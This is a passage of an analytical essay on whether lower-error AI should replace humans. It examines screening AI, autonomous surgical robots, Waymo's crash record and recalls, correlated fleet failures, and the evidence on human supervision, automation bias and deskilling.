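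Setting a separate standard for each kind of error means that fewer false alarms can't offset missed patients. Both the AI and the doctor in the invented example would have failed. IDx-DR still missed about one in eight people with the disease. That is easier to accept for retinopathy than for a fast-growing tumour, because retinopathy usually worsens over years and the patient should have another test in twelve months. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, and for them the realistic alternative to the program is no test.

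Nobody has produced comparable evidence for breast screening by AI alone. In 2023, researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm reported that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. Their senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now replace some radiologists' readings. But two radiologists also read every mammogram in that study, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

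*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUC of AI reading alone at about 0.89. In a new screening programme, the AUC could plausibly be from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the studies' design nor their year of publication explains this spread. The review concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but that there is no evidence for replacing radiologists. It also lists interval-cancer results as missing. MASAI has since reported them, but only for AI working with radiologists.

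### Who decides what the right answer was?

To calculate sensitivity, researchers have to know who was ill. A biopsy can usually show whether a lump is cancer, but doctors only order one if something looks suspicious. A woman whose cancer everyone overlooked therefore counts as healthy until it is found some other way. Following women for two years, as in MASAI, corrects many of these mistakes but misses cancers that grow slowly.

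When researchers rely on experts to judge an image, they often treat the majority vote as the correct answer. Suppose three specialists each give the right yes-or-no answer for 90 percent of eye photographs and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right about 97 percent of the time, so an AI that never made a mistake would appear to be wrong in about 3 percent of cases.

Comparing an AI with the same specialists who set the answers also puts the AI at a disadvantage. Each of the three specialists would disagree with the majority in 9 percent of cases, while an equally accurate specialist or AI outside the panel would disagree in 12 percent. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing the AI with doctors who weren't on the panel, or by giving the panel better evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues gave their graders more detailed photographs and extra scans that the AI didn't see.

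Experts may disagree about whether a radiologist made an error even when they all agree that the woman had cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed 8 of the cancers and that 19 had left no sign. The other 19 had left faint signs, which the reviewers considered significant in 10 cases and non-specific in 9. The original readers therefore made 8, 18, 27 or 46 errors, depending on the definition. The reviewers knew that each woman had developed cancer, which makes a faint sign look more obvious than it did at the time.

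The proportions vary between reviews too. In a Swiss review, radiologists classified 37 of 119 interval cancers as potentially missed and found no visible signs of the other 82 (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). Leaving out those 82 would cut the radiologists' count of misses by more than two thirds. That could be fair for judging the radiologists, since nobody could have seen those cancers. But a patient would want an AI that could detect them, so a comparison between radiologists and an AI should include all 119.

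### Good scores on old scans

Researchers often test AI on stored scans because it is quick and puts no patients at risk. Better results on these scans may not lead to better care, partly because the archive reflects what radiologists found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the AI model Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found at screening, the share was 44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version. The update improved results for cancers that radiologists already catch, so this test gives little reason to expect that it would reduce the number they miss.

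These percentages also don't give the sensitivity of an AI working alone. In MASAI, a score of 10 meant that a second radiologist read the mammogram, but it didn't automatically lead to more tests. An AI that recalled every woman with a 10 might catch most cancers, but we would also need to count how many healthy women it recalled.

An AI can also give a cancer case a high score but mark the wrong place. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the AI marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. Counting high scores alone would have credited it with all 27. A radiologist might have examined the wrong part of the breast in those 11 women and sent them home.

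Even a correct result helps a patient only if it changes their care. Someone with retinopathy has to see a specialist, and treatment has to work better when it starts earlier. A randomized trial that follows patients can measure both, so the MASAI trial is more informative than a high AUC.

### Robots that surgeons operate

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial surgical robots at level 0 on the scale for such robots, meaning they have no autonomy. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, but the outcomes of those operations mainly reflect how well the surgeons operate.

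In gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon has to close and cut the duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and injuring the main duct can cause serious harm. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, cite evidence that these injuries are more common when surgeons use a robot than in ordinary keyhole surgery. Critics reply that the higher rate may come from surgeons who are not yet skilled with the robot because they are still learning to use it. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, also notes that hospitals are inconsistent in how they certify that surgeons are skilled enough for the robotic operation.

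### Eight pig gallbladders

A few research robots do act by themselves. In 2022, a robot called STAR operated on four live pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible system from Johns Hopkins University on eight pig gallbladders. The system completed its part of the operation on all of them without human intervention.

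SRT-H controls a research version of the da Vinci with two AI models. The first turns camera images into a short instruction in words, and the second turns that instruction into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first model can send a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", before the task continues. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows such corrections after the robot tried to clip both tubes at once and after it failed to grab the gallbladder. A success therefore means that the robot finished the job, possibly after making mistakes.

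The job had 17 steps. The robot took hold of the gallbladder, put three clips on one tube and cut it, then did the same to the other tube, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which included more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. Two research assistants with no clinical background, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations. Some recordings began with the instruments in the wrong place, so that the system could learn to recover.

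The robot operated only on organs from dead animals, so there was no bleeding or breathing, though the researchers used red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration. People prepared the training organs by separating the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible, which is itself a difficult part of the operation. They also excluded about 10 percent of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon may discover such an artery halfway through an operation and still has to deal with it. The autonomous part was the clipping and cutting, although ZME Science reported that the robot had "removed gallbladders" and quoted a team member who called it a full procedure.

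### What eight successes can establish

After eight successes in eight operations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/8, or 38 percent. The rule is only approximate for so few cases, and the exact 95 percent limit is 31 percent. The robot's true failure rate on similar gallbladders could therefore be almost a third, and it would still have had a small chance of succeeding in all eight.

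Counting each step as a separate success doesn't help. Eight operations with 17 steps each make 136 steps, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2.2 percent per step. But at that rate, about 31 percent of operations would fail. Even a robot that completed 99 percent of its steps would finish only 84 percent of its operations, unless it could recover from its mistakes. That is a good reason to train a robot in recovery, as Kim and colleagues did.

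Eight operations are also far too few to distinguish a good surgeon from a bad one. Suppose surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A surgeon with ten times that rate would still have a 78 percent chance of getting through eight operations without an injury.

In a later experiment on live animals, reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a surgeon's movements in four rabbits and then had it remove the appendix from four others. It succeeded in three, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 99 percent for the success rate. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. A surgeon told the system which stage of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the stage stopped working properly with the camera they used.

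Their work gives another reason to distrust tests on stored data. They compared 31 designs in a simulator and found that those that best predicted a surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe when they controlled the instruments. This can happen because a recording doesn't react to the AI. In an operation, a small mistake moves the tissue, and the AI then has to work from a situation that may not appear in any recording.

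### A fair trial against surgeons

A trial that could support the comparative argument would first have to specify the task, such as clipping and cutting after a surgeon has exposed both tubes. Once animal studies justified involving patients, researchers could randomly assign each patient to the robot or to a surgeon highly experienced in the operation, with the same exclusions for both groups. A surgeon would stand by to take over from the robot. Each takeover should count against the robot, because otherwise its record would include the surgeon's skill, just as a supervised car's record includes the driver's. People who didn't know whether the robot or a surgeon had operated would then judge the results and follow the patients long enough to find injuries that weren't obvious at first.

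The number of patients needed to show a lower error rate depends on the outcome being measured. If surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without an injury to show that its rate is lower. A trial comparing the two would need roughly 12,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a robot with half the surgeons' injury rate is better. The total of about 24,600 patients would be large for a surgical trial but less than a quarter of the size of MASAI.

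Researchers can't easily build up such numbers in the laboratory. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that someone has to calibrate the robot and reset the scene by hand for each test, usually on one machine at a time. They trained an AI model to generate video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. Success rates in the simulated tests closely tracked those of the real robot on suture pads, and early results on pig gallbladders were promising. Such a simulator could help researchers choose which version to test on the real robot, but Zbinden and colleagues still consider real tests an essential final step.

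The first trials in patients could have a more modest aim, such as measuring how often the surgeon has to take over. Three hundred operations in a row without a takeover would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of operations need one. A robot could pass that test and still injure the bile duct more often than surgeons do, especially if the supervising surgeon didn't notice the injury in time.

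## Can an AI that errs less often still be unacceptable?

A driverless fleet could satisfy the first five premises, save thousands of lives and still fail premise 6 because of whom it hurts or how. The requirement that automated cars cause no more harm overall than comparable human drivers is called positive risk balance, and a German government commission made it a condition for licensing such cars in 2017. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Phil Koopman, the engineer who objected to Waymo's empty miles, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, argue that this requirement is necessary but not sufficient.

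### What else the cars have to do

Koopman and Widen want companies to avoid transferring risk, especially onto vulnerable groups such as children or road workers. They quote Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but people might still reject it.

The cars also mustn't drive negligently, which means with less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. Courts judge a driver's guilt by what he did on the day. Forty years of perfect driving don't excuse running a red light while drunk, and saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide. For similar reasons, the cars should follow the rules of the road unless a reasonable driver would have broken them too. A company that finds a rule too strict should ask lawmakers to change it.

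Finally, the cars should have no unresolved defect that would warrant a recall. NHTSA mostly regulates this way, looking for specific dangerous behaviours rather than comparing cars' crash rates. Koopman explains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* why regulators need both checks. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, there would be more crashes but perhaps no single fault to recall.

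Koopman treats each condition as a threshold, so a very good result on one can't make up for failing another. He also wants companies to follow the industry's safety standards. Once a car meets every threshold, nobody should keep it off the road for being imperfect.

### Ten thousand children

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but each of those 10,000 victims is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public to care more about the children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would have good reason to.

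Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that the number of deaths isn't all that matters. Vehicles killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages on American roads in 2022, so walking to school would become far more dangerous while every other kind of journey became perfectly safe.

The example doesn't show that people should go back to driving themselves, which would kill another 30,000 people a year. Much of the outrage probably comes from how easy the problem would be to fix. A company that knew its cars ran red lights in school zones could keep them out of school zones, and then almost nobody would die. If that were impossible, and the only choice were between 40,000 deaths and these 10,000, refusing the cars would be much less obviously right. The example also combines child victims, lawbreaking and an obvious pattern, so it can't show which of them makes the outcome unacceptable.

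Another of Koopman's examples better supports the condition on risk transfer. Suppose robotaxi passengers never die, but pedestrians die three times as often as they do now. About 22,600 people would die each year, 44 percent fewer than today. Even if no children were involved and no car broke the law, pedestrians could fairly complain that risk had been shifted from passengers to them.

### People die without the cars too

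Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that driverless cars should be compared with human drivers. There were 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, and most of them got little attention because people are used to them. If a regulator keeps a safer fleet off the road, human drivers will kill some people whom the fleet would have spared. Those deaths matter too, even though nobody can tell afterwards which victims would have lived.

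Waymo's record also differs sharply from Koopman's examples, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are down by 93 and 86 percent, respectively. A strict ban on risk transfer could block almost any improvement, because if road users are divided finely enough, some group will always have done worse, if only by chance. Koopman avoids this problem by ruling out only a "substantive" increase in risk for an identifiable group.

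Refusing a safer system does have victims, but that doesn't make every distribution of harm acceptable. If a fleet lowers the risk for pedestrians as well as passengers, its owner can truthfully tell an injured pedestrian that the cars had lowered her risk. If the fleet raised her risk, the owner can only tell her that other people were safer, so transferring risk should require a strong justification. An absolute ban would go too far, because it would forbid a fleet that saved 10,000 passengers if two more pedestrians died.

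Waymo's published results don't separate road crews or children getting off school buses from other pedestrians, even though its cars have repeatedly put both groups at risk.

### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. NHTSA describes a car in Atlanta that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm while students were getting off.

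In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The fault affected all 3,067 cars with the software. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

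*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the school district in Austin had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the fix. In at least one, a person made the mistake. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

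In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The fix may still have lowered the rate of violations, since the first known violation came only eight weeks before it and the period afterwards was longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the problem took about six months to solve.

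Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than people are. It points out that human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. But that count ignores how many miles people drive, so it needs a rough correction. Waymo's cars committed 23 violations in about half a school year, when people would have committed about 5,000. To match the human rate, they would have had to drive about one of every 220 miles driven in the city. If Austin's million or so residents drive as much as the average American, that would be nearly 900,000 Waymo miles a week. Waymo's whole national fleet was driving only about two million miles a week, mostly in other cities.

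Waymo's cars may therefore have passed stopped buses several times as often per mile as people did. The estimate is crude because a taxi on city streets probably meets more school buses per mile than a car that spends half its time on freeways. But the 10,000 violations don't support Waymo's claim.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while its school buses were running, and Waymo refused. If a pause had replaced 50,000 Waymo miles a week with human driving, it would have led to about one extra injury crash every seven weeks, most likely a minor one, based on Waymo's figures for Austin. A short pause still seems worth it, because children learn that cars will stop for the bus, and they cross the road on that assumption.

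### Floods, roadworks and blocked streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The company restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and soon recalled all 3,791 (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). Engineers were still working on a full remedy in mid-May (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The restrictions evidently weren't enough, because Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas that month when cars entered flooded streets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

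The repair for construction zones failed more clearly. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed parts of freeways. It resumed freeway rides in July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, three of them on the last day. For now, the remedy in the latest recall is to keep the cars off freeways.

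There is no good estimate of how often people drive into floods or past traffic cones, because those who do so without crashing have little reason to report it. A regulator that waited for a comparison with human drivers might therefore never act. California's DMV could see without one that the same fault had come back after a repair, and that road workers would bear much of the risk while gaining nothing from a passenger's faster trip. Its ban covers only the roads where the fault appeared. The ban may lead to some deaths if Waymo's cars are otherwise safer than human drivers on freeways, but we don't yet know whether they are.

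A robotaxi that blocks a street can do harm that a crash rate misses. In 2023, San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that nobody definitively showed that any of these delays hurt someone. But if a patient died because an ambulance was stuck behind a robotaxi, the death wouldn't appear in the company's crash statistics. A fair comparison would also need to include how often human drivers get in the way, but there is no matching count for them.

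As recently as December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights during a power failure in San Francisco and blocked other traffic, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This behavior is hard to fix because stopping is often the safest thing for any one car to do when its software can't handle a situation. Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules, such as pulling out of the way whenever a fire truck is nearby with its sirens on, and avoiding any road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

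### When every car makes the same mistake

One driver who freezes at an unlit traffic light is a nuisance, but hundreds of cars that do it at once can block traffic across a district. Such failures are correlated, meaning that when one happens, others are more likely.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any given day. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars share a program with a hidden fault. Each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers the fault, and then all 1,000 cars crash.

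| | Independent drivers | Copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no crashes | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a day with ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one such day in a year | About 1 in 25,000 | 31% |

A thousand crashes in one day would overwhelm the city's ambulances and hospitals, so more of the injured would die than if the crashes had been spread over three years. Someone who cares only about the average number of crashes would ignore this difference and have no reason to prefer either group.

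Correlation also makes a good record less informative. If the 1,000 human drivers went a year without a crash, we could almost rule out that they averaged one a day as a group. But the driverless fleet would have a 69 percent chance of a crash-free year even with the fault still in its software, because its 365,000 days of driving would count as only 365 tests of whether something triggers the fault.

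Real fleets fall between these extremes. The school-bus fault was in every car, but it could appear only when a car met a stopped bus, so the violations came one at a time over several weeks. A power failure or an overloaded phone network can affect hundreds of cars in the same hour. Koopman and Widen also worry about a faulty update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

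Skeptic emphasises that a single repair can correct every copy of a program. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,067 drivers who pass buses that quickly, or perhaps at all. But this advantage depends on the repair working, and Waymo's freeway repair didn't. Updates can also spread new faults, as the one in August 2025 did. A company can limit the damage by installing each update on a few cars first, though a fault with a rare trigger may not show up until the whole fleet has the update.

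### Does it matter whose fault it was?

Fault doesn't matter when counting harm, since a passenger with a broken arm is no better off because the other driver was to blame. Waymo is right to include crashes in its comparison regardless of fault. A fleet that braked for no reason could have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers without being legally at fault in any of them. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that their cars have fewer crashes in total and also cause fewer.

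Koopman thinks a company that wants to learn from a crash should ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided it. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model.

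If Waymo's model is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But an attentive person might already have been driving more slowly, with a school nearby and other children and a crossing guard present. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. This simple calculation leaves out how she was moving, but it shows how much a small difference in speed can matter. Koopman criticises Waymo's model because it covers only what a driver does once the danger is visible.

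Fault matters when an official decides whether a fleet's behaviour is acceptable. Suppose one car hits a child who darts out from between parked cars, and another hits a child who is crossing in front of a stopped school bus. Each counts as one crash, and the injuries may be identical. But the second car broke a rule the child was relying on, and the same program could break it again at another bus stop. An official who watched only for injuries would have found nothing wrong in Austin, because none of the Waymos that passed a stopped school bus hit anyone.

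## Does a human supervisor make a better AI safer?

An official worried about school buses could allow driverless cars but require a person in each one to watch the road and take over when the software goes wrong. Hospitals make a similar compromise when an AI reads a scan and a doctor signs the report. If the AI and its supervisor together made fewer errors than the AI alone, premise 7 would fail, because a third arrangement would be better than either the AI or the human. But a supervisor can also overrule an AI that is right. Experts who could depart from a formula's answer generally did worse than if they had always followed it.

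### When a supervisor helps

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong. A human supervisor corrects 60 percent of the errors but wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 errors. That leaves 85 errors, 15 fewer than the AI would make alone. Engineers then improve the AI until it makes only 20 errors. At the same rates, the supervisor corrects 12 of them and wrongly overturns 49 correct results. That leaves 57 errors, nearly three times as many as the AI would make alone.

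In general, let e be the share of results that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

With the figures above, she helps only while the AI's error rate is higher than about 7.7 percent.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. A driver who brakes for no reason usually delays the passengers by a few seconds, while a driver who fails to brake can kill someone. If each uncorrected error did as much harm as ten needless interventions, 12 corrections would prevent more than twice the harm that 49 needless interventions caused. A supervisor is therefore easier to justify when she can only stop the machine than when she can replace its diagnosis with her own.

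### Teams compared with the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary.

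Adding the AI improved on the humans' results when the humans were better than the AI (0.46), but adding the humans worsened the AI's results when the AI was better (−0.54). The comparative argument assumes that the AI is better, so −0.54 is the relevant figure. The experiments are also a reasonable model of supervision, because a human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems.

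One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and people with the AI's advice 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

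Many of the participants were students or online workers with little at stake, and results varied enormously between experiments, so the average can't predict how a particular hospital would do. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the papers, with only small human checks, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

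Recent trials with doctors have had similar results. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, written descriptions of difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of cases. The figure was 57.5 percent for doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5, a large language model made by OpenAI, and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone. So the doctors who saw the suggestions lost more of GPT-5's correct diagnoses than they corrected wrong ones, by about 20 per 100 cases.

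The doctors in the AI group answered each case alone before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor then corrected the answer in only 85 of them. The group's first answers were right 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors who had no AI. Some doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, though the trial didn't test this.

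In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors came much closer to the AI's own score when they used a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and commented on the disagreements. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference tools, 82 percent if they answered before consulting the AI, and 85 percent if the AI went first. The paper gives the AI's own score as 87 percent in one place and 90 percent in another. Its lead over the doctors who used it wasn't statistically significant, but its score came from only 30 answers. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested that the opinion influenced it anyway, which would make it less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

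Doctors still have something to add to an AI's treatment plans. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. The doctors did better with AI help but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations from the AI. Including these would have made the combined plans better than either the doctors' or the AI's.

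Wu and colleagues also found that AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of these errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. Omissions are hard for a supervisor to catch because a missing test, unlike a dangerous drug, doesn't appear in the plan the doctor is checking.

These trials used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward also has to examine the patient and decide what to ask, so the trials don't show that hospitals would do better without doctors.

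### Accepting too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can keep a human supervisor from catching an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced mammogram readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

Doctors also underuse good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78 percent of them, but seeing its output didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Urging them to trust the AI more might fix this but make automation bias worse.

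Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may protect them from bad suggestions. In the kidney trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But it may also make doctors less willing to correct their own mistakes. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

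### Watching a car that rarely goes wrong

Supervising a car is harder in one respect than checking scans, because the driver has to notice one dangerous moment in hours of uneventful driving and nothing tells her when to pay attention. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. An investigation of crashes can't show how often other drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes, but five seconds is plenty of time for someone watching the road to react.

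People paid to supervise self-driving cars also lose concentration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to predict her path. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone.

As software improves, the person supervising it finds it harder to stay alert. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver catches 99 percent of them, which leaves one crash. If the software improves tenfold but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 percent, there is still one crash. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a person who supervised a car for 13,000 miles a year would wait more than a century, on average, for the first one, and nobody can stay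 ready that long through effort alone.

Worse software can look better if its supervisors are more alert. Suppose one company's software makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and alert supervisors catch nine of them. Another company's software makes two, but its bored supervisors catch neither. The first company has half as many crashes, yet without supervisors its cars would crash five times as often as the second company's. Tesla's published crash rates for supervised cars don't show which company it resembles.

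A driverless safety record doesn't tell us how safe supervised driving would be either. If Waymo sold its software in private cars, an owner might grab the wheel while the car was steering safely around a cyclist, or take over too slowly on a road the software couldn't handle. Waymo's driverless miles include no such handovers, so they can't show how often these would end in a crash.

### Do doctors get worse at working alone?

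People who rely on an AI for long enough may lose some of the skill they need to check it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to highlight growths on the screen but used it only on some days. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

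All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may have concentrated less. They may also have been busier, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

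Examinations with the AI on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could explain both falls, while a loss of unaided skill more naturally explains only the larger one. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at about 0.06 per examination.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3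 percent, but normal learning and differences between the patients may explain the rise.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The trials also counted different things, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure might not have detected the same effect. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors don't rule out a modest fall of about five percentage points.

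Even a temporary fall in doctors' unaided detection would change the human benchmark. At the Polish clinics, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by making the first kind of comparison. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI should therefore compare it with doctors who haven't been using one. A hospital that already uses one needs to know how well its doctors work without it now, so that it can plan for breakdowns.

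### Giving the human different cases

The AI can handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, so that the person doesn't have to check everything. Rajpurkar proposes this for X-rays. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams that divided the work did better than others, but this comparison was exploratory and can't establish that the division caused the difference.

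The table shows how it could work with invented results.

| Cases | Number | AI's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 800 | 8 | 48 |
| AI unsure | 200 | 42 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 80 |

If the AI reads the 800 cases and the doctor reads the other 200, they make 40 errors between them, fewer than either would make alone. But the cases that confuse the AI may also be hard for the doctor. If she made 50 of her 80 errors on those cases, the total would be 58, and the AI would do better alone. A hospital can check this on its own patients before it changes anything. It also has to accept that no human will see the eight errors the AI makes when it is confident. The MASAI trial was more cautious because a radiologist still read even the low-scoring mammograms.

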